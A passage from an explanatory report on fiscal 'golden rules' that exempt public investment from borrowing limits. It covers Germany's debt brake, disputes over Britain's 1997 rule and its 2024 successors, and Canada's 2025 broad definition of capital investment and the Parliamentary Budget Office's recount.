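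The finance ministry (BMF) proposed a small fixed allowance for borrowing, adjusted for the state of the economy, regardless of what the money paid for. It also wanted to stop governments from using asset sales to meet the limit. It cited the ageing population and the EU's deficit rules as further reasons for change. In 2009 parliament replaced the old limit with the "debt brake," which has no general exemption for investment.

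Truger argues that this was the wrong lesson. He says the German rule was not strictly a golden rule, because it capped borrowing at a gross figure that made little economic sense. He would instead exempt net investment as the national accounts measure it, minus weapons and plus investment grants to companies and non-profit organisations, and cap the exemption at 1 or 1.5 percent of GDP. Truger (2016) later points out in *The golden rule of public investment* that the Sachverständigenrat's plan, which more or less became the blueprint for the debt brake, had itself contained a golden rule.

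He also sees signs that the old rule helped. Federal and Länder investment varied less with the economy than investment by municipalities, which had no such exemption and faced strict controls on their deficits. Municipalities also accounted for most of the shortfall when public investment fell below depreciation. This fits the idea that an exemption protects investment, although municipalities differ from higher levels of government in other ways, such as the taxes they depend on.

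The borrowing allowed under a net rule would have depended on how Germany measured net investment. The Sachverständigenrat put net public investment at slightly over 1 percent of GDP in previous years. If the economy grew by a nominal 3.5 percent a year, borrowing that much would eventually bring public debt down to about 35 percent of GDP. But Truger's table shows German net investment averaging zero from 1995 to 2007, which would have allowed almost no lasting borrowing. The Sachverständigenrat used government budget accounts, while Truger's table covers only fixed assets in the national accounts.

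Depreciation is also hard to estimate for individual Länder and municipalities. Truger suggests treating a fixed share of gross investment, between 20 and 50 percent, as net investment if the difficulties prove too great. A government that invested €20 billion could then borrow between €4 billion and €10 billion, depending on the percentage it negotiated.

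## The United Kingdom's golden rule of 1997 and the disputes over what it counted

The British golden rule of 1997 avoided two faults that critics found in Germany's. It treated depreciation as a current cost, and it took its definition of investment from the national accounts, which official statisticians compile. People in Britain therefore argued more about which years and organisations the rule covered than about what counted as investment.

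### Two rules and an economic cycle

Gordon Brown became Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, when Labour came to power in May 1997. HM Treasury's *Stability and Investment for the Long Term* (1998) sets out his two fiscal rules. The golden rule was that, over an economic cycle, the government would borrow only for investment. The sustainable investment rule was that it would keep net debt at a "stable and prudent" level, which the Treasury took to mean below 40 percent of GDP. Net debt is what the public sector owes minus its short-term financial assets, such as foreign exchange reserves.

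The Treasury blamed earlier limits on total spending for cuts to investment. Net public investment had fallen from 3 percent of GDP in 1978-79 to a planned 0.75 percent in 1998-99, and privatisation explained only part of the fall. Over the previous economic cycle, current spending had also exceeded revenue by an average of more than 1.5 percent of GDP a year.

The debt ceiling limited the investment that the golden rule exempted. If a government borrows the same share of GDP every year, its debt eventually settles at that share divided by the economy's growth rate in cash terms. Chote, Emmerson and Tetlow (2009) work through the numbers in *The fiscal rules and policy framework*, written for the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute in London. With real growth and inflation of 2.5 percent each, the economy grows by about 5 percent a year in cash terms, so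 a government that balanced its current budget could borrow 2 percent of GDP a year for net investment and hold its debt at 40 percent of GDP.

Both rules operated within the Code for Fiscal Stability, which the Treasury published in March 1998 and Parliament made law that year. The Code required fiscal policy to follow five principles: transparency, stability, responsibility, fairness and efficiency. These were too general to determine whether a particular budget complied, and the Code left governments to choose their own numerical rules. Its practical requirements were mostly about disclosure. Governments had to state their objectives, publish a report before each budget and account regularly for their progress. According to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, the Treasury also had to invite the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, to audit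 any change to the key assumptions behind its forecasts.

The Treasury tested compliance with the golden rule by averaging each year's current balance, as a percentage of GDP, over the cycle. The rule was met if the average was zero or more. The Treasury confirmed that current spending included depreciation and that all the figures followed the national accounts (Hansard 2002). Even so, the boundary between current and capital spending was not a good guide to who benefits. IFS's *Planning the public finances* (2004) pointed out that it is hard to tell which spending benefits future generations. Chote and colleagues still thought the rule might be useful as a rough rule of thumb.

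Averaging over a cycle kept the rule from forcing tax rises or spending cuts in every downturn. The Treasury estimated that when national income rises by 1 percent relative to its sustainable level, the current balance improves by about 0.7 percent of national income over two years, and that a fall does the reverse. But the method required deciding when a cycle began and ended. The Treasury counted a new cycle from when output rose from below its sustainable level to above it. Nobody can observe that level directly, so the Treasury had to estimate it while also trying to meet the rule.

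In 2004 there was a dispute over how to calculate the average. Most commentators had been adding up the surpluses in cash and subtracting the deficits, and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, an independent forecaster, found that on this basis Brown was on course to break the rule. Thornton (2005), in *How Brown bent his Golden Rule*, reported in The Independent that the Treasury insisted on averaging percentages of GDP. For example, a government that runs a surplus of 10 when GDP is 1,000 and later a deficit of 11 when GDP is 1,250 has overspent by 1 in cash. As percentages of GDP, the surplus is 1% and the deficit is 0.88%, so the average is slightly positive and the government meets the rule.

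There is a good argument for the Treasury's method, since the same deficit is a heavier burden on a smaller economy. The method would also have worked against the government in any cycle that began with deficits and ended with surpluses, and Thornton noted that the next cycle looked likely to begin with deficits.

### Moving the start of the cycle

On 19 July 2005 the Treasury announced that the current economic cycle had begun in 1997, not 1999. Statisticians had raised their estimate of average growth between 1997 and 2000 from 2.6 to 3.5 percent a year. *Bending the rules?* (Emmerson 2005) explains that, on the old figures, output had been below its sustainable level in the spring of 1999 and then risen above it, so a new cycle had begun that summer. On the new figures, output had not been below that level in 1999, so the cycle had to have started earlier.

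The change brought two more years of surpluses into the average. Thornton valued them at £9 billion. Emmerson put them at 1 percent of national income, or £12.5 billion based on the size of the economy in 2005.

Brown told Parliament that he would meet the rule "irrespective" of which year the cycle began. This was correct on the Treasury's forecasts. But the IFS expected a current deficit of 1.1 percent of national income in 2005-06, when the Treasury thought the cycle would end. On that forecast, Brown would meet the rule if the cycle had begun in 1997 but break it if it had begun in 1999.

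Critics objected to the Treasury's role as much as to the date. Peter Spencer, an economist whom Thornton quoted, called the Chancellor "judge, jury and executioner" of his own rule. The two main opposition parties and the IFS wanted an independent body to take over the key judgments. Emmerson thought the new date reasonable, but expected cynics to doubt that the Chancellor would have made the change if it had hurt him.

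The National Audit Office audited the new date at Brown's request and concluded in 2005 that there were reasonable grounds for it. According to its *Audit of Assumptions for the 2008 Pre-Budget Report* (2008), later revisions to the data strengthened the case. The auditors had more doubts about the method. The Treasury judged when the economy was on trend from more than twenty indicators, such as the share of manufacturers working at full capacity and the share of firms struggling to recruit skilled staff. It had no fixed way of weighting them, so other people with the same data might arrive at a different date. In 2005 the auditors recommended that the Treasury publish a full account of its reasoning, which it did in November 2008.

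The end date was just as uncertain. The Treasury's 2004 report implied a seven-year cycle, and Frayne (2005), in *Meeting the fiscal rules?*, raised the possibility of a twelve-year one. In 2008 the Treasury decided that the cycle had ended in the second half of 2006, after almost ten years. The National Audit Office found that the economy might also have been on trend around the beginning of 2004. Ending the cycle in 2004 would have made the golden rule easier to meet, because the current budget had gone into deficit in 2002-03 and the later deficits would have counted towards the next cycle. The Treasury therefore did not always choose the date that suited it best, although the earlier date would have meant starting the next cycle in deficit.

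The new start date did not change whether the government met the rule. Chote and colleagues calculate that the current budget was in surplus by an average of 0.14 percent of national income a year from 1997-98 to 2006-07, or £2 billion a year in 2008-09 terms. The government would also have narrowly met the rule if the cycle had run from 1999-2000 to 2005-06.

A deeper problem was that the rule let old data determine how much the government could borrow now. As The Independent reported, Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, observed that a small revision to national income six years earlier gave no new information about the health of the public finances. It could still add £9 billion or more to what the government could borrow before the cycle closed. Conversely, a chancellor might have to raise taxes because of a predecessor's forecasting errors. Emmerson suggested testing instead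 whether future revenue was likely to cover future current spending. Later governments adopted tests of this kind, which created different problems.

### The road maintenance correction

Five months before the Treasury moved the dates of the economic cycle, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the national accounts, announced that it was correcting its figures for England's motorways and trunk roads because it had been counting the wear on them twice.

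The Highways Agency, which maintained these roads, used renewals accounting. It assumed that it would keep the network in a constant condition, recorded the necessary repairs as current spending and charged no depreciation. The ONS separately estimated depreciation on all central government assets, including these roads, and the current balance subtracted both amounts. If roads lost 10 in value over a year and the agency spent 10 restoring them, the cost to the taxpayer was 10, but the official figures showed 20.

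The ONS could correct this by removing its own depreciation estimate for the roads, or by keeping the depreciation and moving the repairs from current to capital spending. Both options would improve the current balance by the same amount. The ONS chose to remove the depreciation, which left government borrowing unchanged. In its inquiry report, *Revisions to Public Sector Finances* (2005), the Statistics Commission, which then oversaw official statistics, put the improvement in the current balance at about £0.4 billion a year, or around £3 billion over the seven-year cycle the Treasury was using.

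Road repairs remained current spending after this change, and taxpayers still had to cover them. The Statistics Commission found that the ONS had not reclassified any spending, and it called the use of that word unhelpful. Before the ONS published the details, Public Finance's *Roads ride to the aid of Golden Rule* (2005) had described the change as relabeling repairs as investment and reported that it might be worth £10 billion. Thornton also wrote that the ONS had wrongly recorded £3 billion of road spending as current.

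The timing still aroused suspicion. The ONS published the figures on 28 February 2005, less than three weeks before the Budget and with a general election expected in May. According to Public Finance's *Public sceptical about statistics, finds ONS* (2005), the IFS estimated that Brown could now borrow an extra £3.4 billion by the end of the cycle without breaking the rule. Oliver Letwin, the opposition's finance spokesman, said people would inevitably suspect that someone was fiddling the figures. Christine Frayne of the IFS called the revisions "conveniently timed" but saw no evidence that the ONS had acted improperly.

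The Statistics Commission reviewed the internal documents, found the correction justified and saw no evidence of inappropriate involvement by Treasury ministers or policy officials. ONS staff had spotted the double counting in October 2002, while reviewing a paper on an unrelated measurement question. They then discussed it for two years, partly because they disagreed about whether there was an error and were unsure what the European Union's statistical office would accept. In July 2004 the ONS adopted a policy of correcting the public finance figures promptly, without waiting for the slower revision of the national accounts. In December its statisticians decided to make the correction, but they missed the January release because they had not finished checking the data. The Treasury confirmed that its ministers first heard of the work on 15 February.

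Other revisions went against Brown, which suggests that the ONS was not trying to rescue the golden rule. In the same release as the road correction, the ONS raised its figure for spending in 2003-04 by more than £1 billion, so the cumulative surplus for the first five years of the cycle rose by £1.0 billion instead of £2.1 billion. The Independent reported another revision that cut the margin for meeting the rule from £6 billion to £4 billion. The ONS had also not yet corrected the same double counting for roads in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, although doing so would have helped Brown further.

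### Hospitals and railways outside the debt figures

The disputes over private finance contracts and the railways concerned the perimeter, meaning which bodies' spending and debt count. They mainly affected the debt rule, whose 40 percent ceiling applied to debt whatever the government had bought with it. The golden rule already exempted borrowing to build a hospital, so a government gained little under that rule by getting someone else to borrow the money.

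Under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), a private company financed and built an asset such as a hospital or school, and the public sector paid to use it under a long contract that usually covered services too. If the government had borrowed £100 million to build the hospital itself, net debt would have risen by £100 million straight away. When accountants judged that a PFI hospital belonged on the company's balance sheet, net debt did not rise, and the public sector recorded its payments as they fell due.

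Chote and colleagues found that by November 2008 the public sector had signed PFI contracts for assets worth £62.8 billion, of which £38.0 billion was off its balance sheet. They estimated that future payments under the contracts, including those for services, were worth about £130 billion. The Treasury had said in 1998 that private finance encouraged value for money and efficient use of resources. That may have been true of particular projects, and would have been a good reason to use private finance even if the debt had counted. Chote and colleagues thought private finance inappropriate when its purpose was to keep the headline debt figure low. *From fiscal rules to fiscal traffic lights* (Zaranko 2026), also published by the IFS, concludes that keeping the figure low was at least part of the reason PFI was so widely used.

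The railways had a similar effect on the debt figures. Railtrack, a private company, owned the tracks until Stephen Byers, the transport secretary, put it into insolvency and Network Rail, a not-for-profit company, took over. The ONS still classified Network Rail's debt, about £21 billion in 2005, as private. The National Audit Office treated the company differently because it applies the rules for government accounts rather than those for national statistics. Classification was difficult partly because the government would probably have had to step in if Network Rail had got into serious trouble. Chote and colleagues expected the ONS to move the debt into the public sector if that happened, even without a formal nationalisation.

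In March 2008, before the full force of the financial crisis, net debt was £526.8 billion, or 36.5 percent of GDP. Adding the £38.0 billion of PFI assets would have raised it to about 39 percent, and also adding Network Rail's debt, which was £20.5 billion that September, would have raised it to about 40.6 percent, just over the ceiling. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different months and the value of a building is not the same as the debt outstanding on it. But it suggests that by 2008, whether the government met its debt rule could depend on which liabilities statisticians counted as public debt.

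Public-sector pensions were a much larger omission, and they did affect the golden rule. Most were unfunded, so the government paid them out of current revenue. The official estimate of the pensions it had already promised was about £650 billion in March 2006, more than net debt. A nurse's pension counted as current spending when she retired, not when she earned it. A government could therefore have improved its current balance by offering staff better pensions in place of higher pay. Two other IFS researchers, Bozio and Johnson, had argued that the opposite exchange, higher pay for less generous pensions, might give taxpayers better value, but it would have made the current balance look worse. Chote and colleagues suggested that the government aim for a current surplus large enough to cover any new pension costs it was passing on to later taxpayers.

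### Convenient changes and optimistic forecasts

Neither official review found that anyone had manipulated the figures. The road correction has the strongest defence, since the ONS fixed a real error and the Statistics Commission could trace the decision through its papers. The case for the new cycle date is weaker because the National Audit Office could say that 1997 was a reasonable choice, but not whether the Treasury would have reconsidered the date if it had not been at risk of breaking the rule.

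Chote and colleagues thought that the changes to the way the Treasury judged compliance "could be justified in their own right." Besides the new start date and the method of averaging, they mention that the Treasury might stop counting the last year of one cycle again as the first year of the next, which officials declined to rule out before a parliamentary committee. But the rule's credibility suffered because each change made it easier to meet at a convenient time. *Fiscal rules in the UK since 1997*, from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, also reports that the government changed how it assessed the golden rule when it looked likely to miss it.

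PFI is different because the government changed what it did as well as what it recorded. Companies financed the hospitals and ran some of the services, under contracts that the public sector would not otherwise have signed. If the main aim was to keep debt off the books, taxpayers may have ended up with worse deals, which is more serious than a misleading statistic.

The Treasury's forecasts probably did more than any of these changes to weaken the golden rule. In the 2002 Budget, the Treasury expected current surpluses for years. The current budget went into deficit in 2002-03, and the Treasury kept wrongly forecasting a return to surplus. By the 2008 Budget it was expecting eight deficits in a row. A government that forecasts a surplus can borrow for current spending now and still claim to be on course to meet the rule, without relabeling anything. As the figures weakened, Brown put off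 the necessary tax increases and spending cuts until after the 2005 election.

It is hard to know how much of this optimism was deliberate. Chote and colleagues attribute some of it to unexpectedly weak tax revenue from the financial sector after the stock market fell between 2000 and 2002. Zaranko is harsher, saying that the Treasury's tendency to "fudge its forecasts" in the 2000s was one reason for the later creation of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which took over forecasting.

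By the start of 2007, before the financial crisis, the rules had lost much of their authority. The Financial Times surveyed independent economists that New Year and found that almost none still used the rules to judge the health of the public finances.

### Investment rose, then the rules went

Public investment increased under the two rules. In 1998 the Treasury planned to raise net investment from 0.75 percent of GDP to 1.5 percent by the end of the parliament. It had reached about 2 percent by the time of HM Treasury's *2005 Pre-Budget Report* (2005), and the government planned to raise it to 2.25 percent by 2007-08. These figures exclude assets that companies financed off the public balance sheet.

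The government gave departments separate allowances for current and capital spending to help meet the golden rule. This made it harder for a minister to postpone construction to pay wages. But Labour came to office wanting to rebuild public services, and it increased current spending too. It also had room to borrow, because it had tightened fiscal policy by about 4 percent of GDP between 1996-97 and 2000-01. A government with those aims and that much room might have invested more under another rule. The British experience is consistent with the idea that exempting investment protects it, but it cannot show how much of the increase in investment the exemption caused.

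It also cannot show how much the golden rule improved the current balance. Had the rule applied to the two cycles between 1978 and 1997, the Conservative governments would have missed it by more than £26 billion a year in 2008-09 terms. Labour met it in the next cycle, but Chote and colleagues attribute this to the early tightening, part of which Brown inherited. That tightening built up a cushion just large enough to absorb the later deficits.

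In November 2008 Brown's successor, Alistair Darling, suspended both rules and replaced them with a "temporary operating rule," a looser promise to strengthen the public finances over the medium term. He said the government could not have anticipated the shocks to the economy and needed flexibility to respond. The Treasury expected net debt to pass 40 percent of national income that year and to peak at 57.4 percent in 2013-14, even without the cost of its bank rescues. IFS (2008) put the cumulative current surplus for the 1997 to 2006 cycle at £20 billion in 2008-09 terms, and the expected deficit for the following cycle at £296 billion.

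Chote and colleagues thought the suspension sensible, since complying would have required draconian tax rises or spending cuts. They also doubted that better behaviour earlier would have saved the rules. Even if debt had stayed near 30 percent of national income, as the Treasury had forecast in 2002, the expected increase of 21 percentage points would have taken it well past the ceiling. The redating, the road correction and the PFI contracts therefore help explain why few people still trusted the rules, but they cannot explain why the rules ended.

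Later rules did not last as long. The Institute for Government counts ten sets of fiscal rules in the United Kingdom since 1997, and finds that governments met, or were on course to meet, only 11 of the 26 rules in the sets before the current one.

### The rules of October 2024

Rachel Reeves, who became chancellor when Labour returned to power in July 2024, brought back the separation between current spending and investment. Her Conservative predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, had targeted the overall deficit, which includes investment. The Institute for Government's *Current UK fiscal rules* describes a "stability rule", which requires the current budget to be in balance or surplus in 2029-30, and an "investment rule", which requires net financial liabilities to be lower as a share of GDP in 2029-30 than in the year before. From 2026-27 the target year for both is the third year of the forecast,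 so it moves forward each year. A separate cap covers about half of welfare spending.

These rules do not require anyone to decide when an economic cycle starts and ends, and the OBR, not the Treasury, judges whether the government is on course to meet them. But the test applies to a forecast for a later year, so a deficit on the current budget in 2026-27 would not breach the rule.

The new debt measure changes what the government can borrow for. The old measure, net debt, subtracted only assets the government could sell quickly, such as foreign currency. The new one, net financial liabilities, also subtracts loans the government has made, including student loans, and its shareholdings in companies. It also adds some obligations, such as those of funded public pension schemes. The table shows the immediate effect of borrowing £10 billion for different purposes.

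| Use of the £10 billion | Current balance | Net debt | Net financial liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Worse by 10 | Up 10 | Up 10 |
| A railway | No change | Up 10 | Up 10 |
| Loans worth £10 billion | No change | Up 10 | No change |
| Shares worth £10 billion | No change | Up 10 | No change |

The stability rule exempts spending on the railway, but the investment rule still counts the debt that paid for it. Neither rule counts loans or share purchases made at full value. The government therefore has a reason to lend to a company, or buy a stake in it, when it might otherwise have given a grant.

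There are good reasons for counting these assets. When the British government rescued Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in the financial crisis, statisticians added about £82 billion to net debt because they counted the bank's debts but not the mortgages it held. According to Zaranko, the focus on debt in the 2010s also encouraged the government to sell student loans, allegedly for less than they were worth, because the cash reduced net debt, the old measure. Under the new measure, selling a loan worth 10 for 8 raises net financial liabilities by 2.

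Germany's old borrowing limit also exempted loans and shareholdings, but the British rules are stricter about asset sales, because spending the proceeds on salaries would worsen the current balance and increase net financial liabilities. The British rules depend on honest valuation. If the government lends £10 billion to companies that will repay only £6 billion, the measure understates the cost by £4 billion until someone marks the loans down. The Institute for Government notes that the government has promised spending controls on financial investments, with oversight from the National Audit Office and newer bodies.

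In October 2026, with John Healey now chancellor, the OBR forecast that the government would meet both main rules in 2029-30. It expected a current surplus of £15 billion that year, down from more than £20 billion at Reeves's last fiscal event. It expected net financial liabilities to peak at 83.8 percent of GDP in 2027-28 and then fall, with £24 billion to spare against the investment rule. Welfare spending was on course to exceed its cap by £3 billion, though the government does not have to act on this until the first budget of the next parliament.

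It is less clear how strictly the stability rule will define balance. The Institute for Government says that from 2026-27 a deficit of up to 0.5 percent of GDP would still count as balance. Zaranko, citing the latest version of the charter that contains the rules, treats such a range as a feature of the previous version. Half a percent of GDP is now about £16 billion, as much as the entire forecast surplus.

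Zaranko calls the 2024 rules "thoughtfully designed." He thinks the shorter forecast horizon and a review every two years that sets departments' budgets for at least three years will make it harder to comply by promising cuts that never happen. His main complaint is about "headroom," the margin by which the government expects to meet its tightest rule. Chancellors try to keep it small, so the limit on borrowing has in practice become a target. Headroom averaged about £33 billion before November 2022 and about £12 billion between then and November 2025, in current prices.

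Forecasts move by more than that for reasons unrelated to policy. In November 2025, headroom was about £22 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP, and Zaranko calculates that changes between forecasts would have wiped out a margin of that size 19 percent of the time since 2010. A margin of 0.3 percent of GDP would have disappeared 34 percent of the time. The £15 billion margin of October 2026 lies between these two sizes. When headroom shrinks, chancellors hurriedly adjust taxes or spending plans, as with the welfare cuts of March 2025, which soon unravelled. When it grows, they usually spend most of it.

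The moving target year adds to the problem, because a chancellor can promise to tighten policy in three years' time and make the same promise a year later. The forward-looking tests that later governments adopted have this weakness. They ended the argument about when the economic cycle began, but they also removed the fixed date for checking whether the government had met the rule.

Zaranko proposes eventually replacing the pass-or-fail rules with eight to ten indicators, including borrowing, debt and debt interest, which the OBR would rate red, amber or green. A chancellor would then have less to gain from improving one figure in one year. He accepts that this system might restrain borrowing less than the rules do, and he advises against introducing it soon, because investors would probably infer that the government meant to borrow more.

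## Canada's broad definition of capital and Singapore's narrow one

Britain takes its definition of investment from the national accounts. In October 2025, Canada's finance ministry wrote its own definition, which covers public works as well as tax breaks and subsidies for private companies. Singapore exempts only a few very large projects that the government owns.

Mark Carney, who became Canada's prime minister in 2025, promised that within three years the federal government would pay its operating costs out of revenue and borrow only to invest. The target year is 2028-29, the fiscal year that starts in April 2028. The government calls this target a "fiscal anchor," and its other anchor is a deficit that keeps falling as a share of GDP. The November 2025 budget dropped an older anchor, reducing debt as a share of GDP, so Canada, unlike Britain, has no debt rule alongside its golden rule.

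The Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO), Parliament's independent fiscal analyst, noted early on that Canada's government had set a target for its operating budget before defining what that budget contained. So when the ministry drew the line between operating and capital spending, it already knew which target the line would help it meet.

### Six categories and two tests

The Government of Canada's 6 October 2025 announcement, *Modernizing Canada's Budgeting Approach*, defines capital investment as any government expense or tax expenditure that contributes to public or private capital formation. A tax expenditure is revenue a government gives up through a tax break, and capital formation means adding lasting assets. The assets can belong to the federal government, a province, an Indigenous community or a company.

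Within that broad definition, the Canadian government says it focuses on spending that meets two criteria. "Conditionality" means that recipients must invest in capital to get the benefit. "Clear linkage" means that the spending encourages or enables investment in identifiable sectors or projects.

The Government of Canada's *Annex 2* (2025), published with the November budget, sorts the qualifying spending into six categories:

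- Capital transfers are grants that provinces, cities, Indigenous communities or companies must spend on assets. An unrestricted grant counts as operating spending.
- Amortization is depreciation on assets the federal government owns.
- Capital-focused tax incentives include credits for clean-energy investment, faster write-offs for equipment, and film and video credits.
- Private research and development covers grants and, for the most part, a long-standing tax incentive for companies that do research.
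- Support for large private investments consists, in the budget's projections, of subsidies for battery manufacturing.
- Housing measures include funds for affordable homes, loans for apartment construction and some tax relief.

Canada classes everything else as operating spending, including salaries, benefits paid to individuals, and the health and social transfers that make up much of what the federal government sends to the provinces. At least on wages, Canada is stricter than New York City was when it sold bonds to cover back pay.

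The battery subsidies are the hardest to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of investment. According to the annex, these payments are meant to support operating costs. They qualify because each company signs a contract that obliges it to make certain capital investments, and the conditionality test depends on what the recipient must do to get the money, not on what the money pays for. Suppose a government agrees to pay a manufacturer a subsidy on every battery it sells, provided that it first builds a factory. The deal meets the test, even though the subsidy may go on wages and materials for years after the factory opens.

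Under either test, an investment can qualify even if it would have happened anyway. A company that had already decided to replace its machinery can claim a credit, and the government will record the full cost of the credit as capital even though it led to no additional machinery. The Parliamentary Budget Office's first assessment, *The Government's New Budgeting Approach*, similarly pointed out that the cost of a tax break or production subsidy does not necessarily equal the amount of capital formation that results.

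Tax incentives also affect the operating balance. Suppose companies would owe 100 in tax, but an investment credit reduces this to 90, and the government has 95 of salaries to pay. Under the framework, the credit counts as 10 of capital investment, so the operating balance excludes it. The balance shows a surplus of 5, as if the government had collected the full 100, but the government still has to borrow 5 to pay the salaries.

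### Why the government wanted a broad definition

The government's main argument is about productivity. Between the start of 2000 and mid-2025, inflation-adjusted business investment outside housing rose 55 percent in Canada and 131 percent in the United States. Canadian investment peaked in late 2014, fell sharply over the next two years and has not fully recovered.

The composition of that investment helps explain why the framework extends so far into the private sector. In 2023 Canada invested a larger share of GDP than the United States in non-residential buildings and structures (7.8 percent against 4.8), but a smaller share in machinery and equipment (3.8 against 5.9) and a much smaller share in intellectual property such as software and research (3.3 against 6.8). Companies make most of the investment in the last two categories, so a definition limited to roads and government buildings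 would favour structures, where Canada already invests plenty.

That is a good reason to encourage companies to invest, but not obviously a reason to exempt the cost from a limit on borrowing, because the government could offer the same tax credit and pay for it from other revenue. Buiter made the same objection to the British golden rule. The case for borrowing is also weaker when a cost recurs every year. The research incentive has existed for decades, so it would be current spending by the New York state comptroller's standard.

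The government also defended the framework as a gain in transparency. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, called it "an additional lens" that replaced nothing, iNFOnews reported. This is fair, because the Public Accounts, the government's audited financial statements, still follow Canadian accounting standards. The annex also breaks down the capital total by programme, in millions of dollars, so anyone who disagrees with the definition can subtract the items they object to.

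In *Fall Budgets Good; New Capital Investment Definition Bad*, Giroux and Laurin of the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, accuse the government of "re-labelling the budget figures to show a smaller deficit" and suspect it did so mainly to justify higher spending. Yves Giroux is a former Parliamentary Budget Officer. Their description is a little unfair, because the framework does not change the overall deficit, which the government still publishes. But the government promised to balance the operating budget, and that balance depends on which spending is labelled as capital.

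### The recount of November 2025

Ten days after the budget, the PBO published its own count. Nicol and Stanton (2025), in *Budget 2025*, a report for members of Parliament, went through the government's capital spending and kept only what they considered closer to the international standard for national accounts. Over the six years from 2024-25 to 2029-30 they counted $217.3 billion of capital investment, about $94 billion or 30 percent less than the government had. (Dollars are Canadian unless marked S$.)

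The table shows six-year totals for each category, calculated from the government's detailed figures using the PBO's rules. The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Category | Government ($ billion) | PBO ($ billion) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital transfers | 141.6 | 141.6 | 0 |
| Amortization of federal assets | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0 |
| Capital-focused tax incentives | 47.7 | 0 | −47.7 |
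| Private research and development | 34.3 | 0 | −34.3 |
| Support for large private investments | 10.4 | 0 | −10.4 |
| Housing measures | 28.4 | 23.9 | −4.6 |
| Planned savings from a spending review | −2.7 | Not subtracted | +2.7 |
| **Total** | **311.5** | **217.3** | **−94.2** |

Tax incentives for investment account for half of the gap. Most of the research category is also a tax incentive, so the dispute is largely about whether forgone tax revenue counts as investment. The PBO accepted the grants to provinces, cities and companies, which are by far the largest category, and most of the housing programmes.

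The budget projected an overall deficit of $57.9 billion in 2028-29, the target year. It classified $59.7 billion of spending and tax relief as capital, which left an operating surplus of $1.7 billion. Using the PBO's figure of $39.8 billion for capital turns that surplus into an operating deficit of $18.1 billion.

| | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating balance, government definition ($ billion) | −33.0 | −8.7 | −5.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
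| Operating balance, PBO definition ($ billion) | −45.8 | −25.3 | −23.3 | −18.1 | −17.6 |

The surplus was so small that reclassifying only part of the $20 billion of disputed items would have eliminated it. The battery subsidies, the smallest of the three categories the PBO rejected outright, come to $2.8 billion in 2028-29. If the government had classified them alone as operating spending, it would have projected a deficit of about $1.1 billion and missed its target. The research tax incentive, at $5.5 billion that year, is more than three times the surplus.

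None of this shows that the ministry worked backwards from the target. It could have been thinking about the productivity problem and reached a surplus by luck. But Canada is closer than Britain to the simple example of relabeled road maintenance, because programmes that long predate the framework moved into the exempt category and continued as before.

The recount also showed that, by the government's own definition, the operating budget would have been in surplus from 2026-27 onwards without the measures the government had announced since late 2024. Those measures added $87.0 billion to operating costs over five years and $38.7 billion to capital investment.

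The government presented the budget as a shift towards investment, and its annex shows annual capital investment nearly doubling, from $32.2 billion in 2024-25 to $59.6 billion in 2029-30. About two-thirds of that increase was already in the baseline, the annex's projection for existing programmes. The rest, about $9 billion, came from new measures, net of planned savings.

### Wear that never reaches the operating balance

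Unlike the British rule, Canada's framework treats amortization as capital, so the operating balance excludes it. The PBO kept this treatment in its recount, which therefore shows a better operating balance than if it had counted amortization as operating spending.

Suppose Canada's federal government borrows $1 billion for a building that will last forty years. Its accounting rules spread the price over the building's life, adding $25 million of amortization to the deficit each year. Britain's rule would exempt the purchase but require revenue to cover the $25 million a year. Canada's framework, which is the gross form of the golden rule, exempts the amortization too, so revenue has to cover the interest on the loan but never the cost of the building.

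The annex's comparison shows that neither the United Kingdom nor Singapore exempts amortization. If the PBO had also treated amortization as an operating cost, the 2028-29 deficit of $18.1 billion would have been about $29 billion. The government expects amortization, and therefore the exemption, to more than double from $6.0 billion in 2024-25 to $12.5 billion in 2029-30, partly because of new military equipment.

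The overall deficit does include amortization, but it isn't a good guide to how much Canada will borrow. The PBO's regular forecast, *Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (Giswold, Kpekou Tossou and colleagues, October 2026), projected $333.3 billion of deficits over five years and $732.9 billion of new borrowing. The extra borrowing pays for loans, capital assets, defence purchases and financial assets, which add to the debt immediately but count toward the deficit slowly or not at all.

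### Two farm programmes and a $36 billion deduction

In September 2026 Carney told an investment conference that the operating budget would balance in 2027-28, a year early. According to CityNews' *Ottawa's summer spending flurry offset by stronger GDP, oil revenues* (2026), Champagne's spokesman John Fragos credited "fiscal prudence, discipline and spending efficiency." Randall Bartlett, deputy chief economist at the financial group Desjardins, gave more of the credit to the economy. Federal revenue from April to June was 10 percent higher than a year earlier, partly because of high oil prices. The government had expected growth of about 3.5 percent for the whole year.

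At the same conference, the government announced the "productivity mega-deduction," a tax break for business investment expected to cost $36 billion over five years. The government's 2025 annex had classified a much smaller measure, the Productivity Super-Deduction, as capital. Bartlett argued that the new deduction belongs in the operating budget, because a capital investment in the Public Accounts is an asset on the federal balance sheet and the deduction creates no such asset. That standard is stricter than the PBO's, because the PBO accepts a federal grant for a city's water main as capital even though the grant creates no federal asset.

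The classification of this one deduction could decide whether the government meets its target. The deduction will cost about $7 billion a year on average, though this may vary from year to year. In October, Giswold and colleagues projected an operating surplus of $6.2 billion for 2028-29.

On 24 September, nine days after Carney's announcement, the Parliamentary Budget Officer reported on how the government was classifying its spending. *Definitions in Ottawa's budget framework are inconsistent*, a Canadian Press story published by Narcity, describes the report's example of two agriculture department programmes. Agricultural Clean Technology and Agricultural Climate Solutions both encourage farms to invest in technology that reduces greenhouse gas emissions, but only the first counts as capital.

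There may be a good reason for the difference, since one programme might require farmers to buy equipment while the other also pays for advice. But the PBO found many programmes that could arguably go in either category, and said that the government had no "consistent, published rationale" for its choices. Without one, nobody outside the ministry can predict how it will classify the next programme or tell whether it has changed its approach. The PBO did credit the government with being more open about how tax incentives and loan guarantees help it meet the target.

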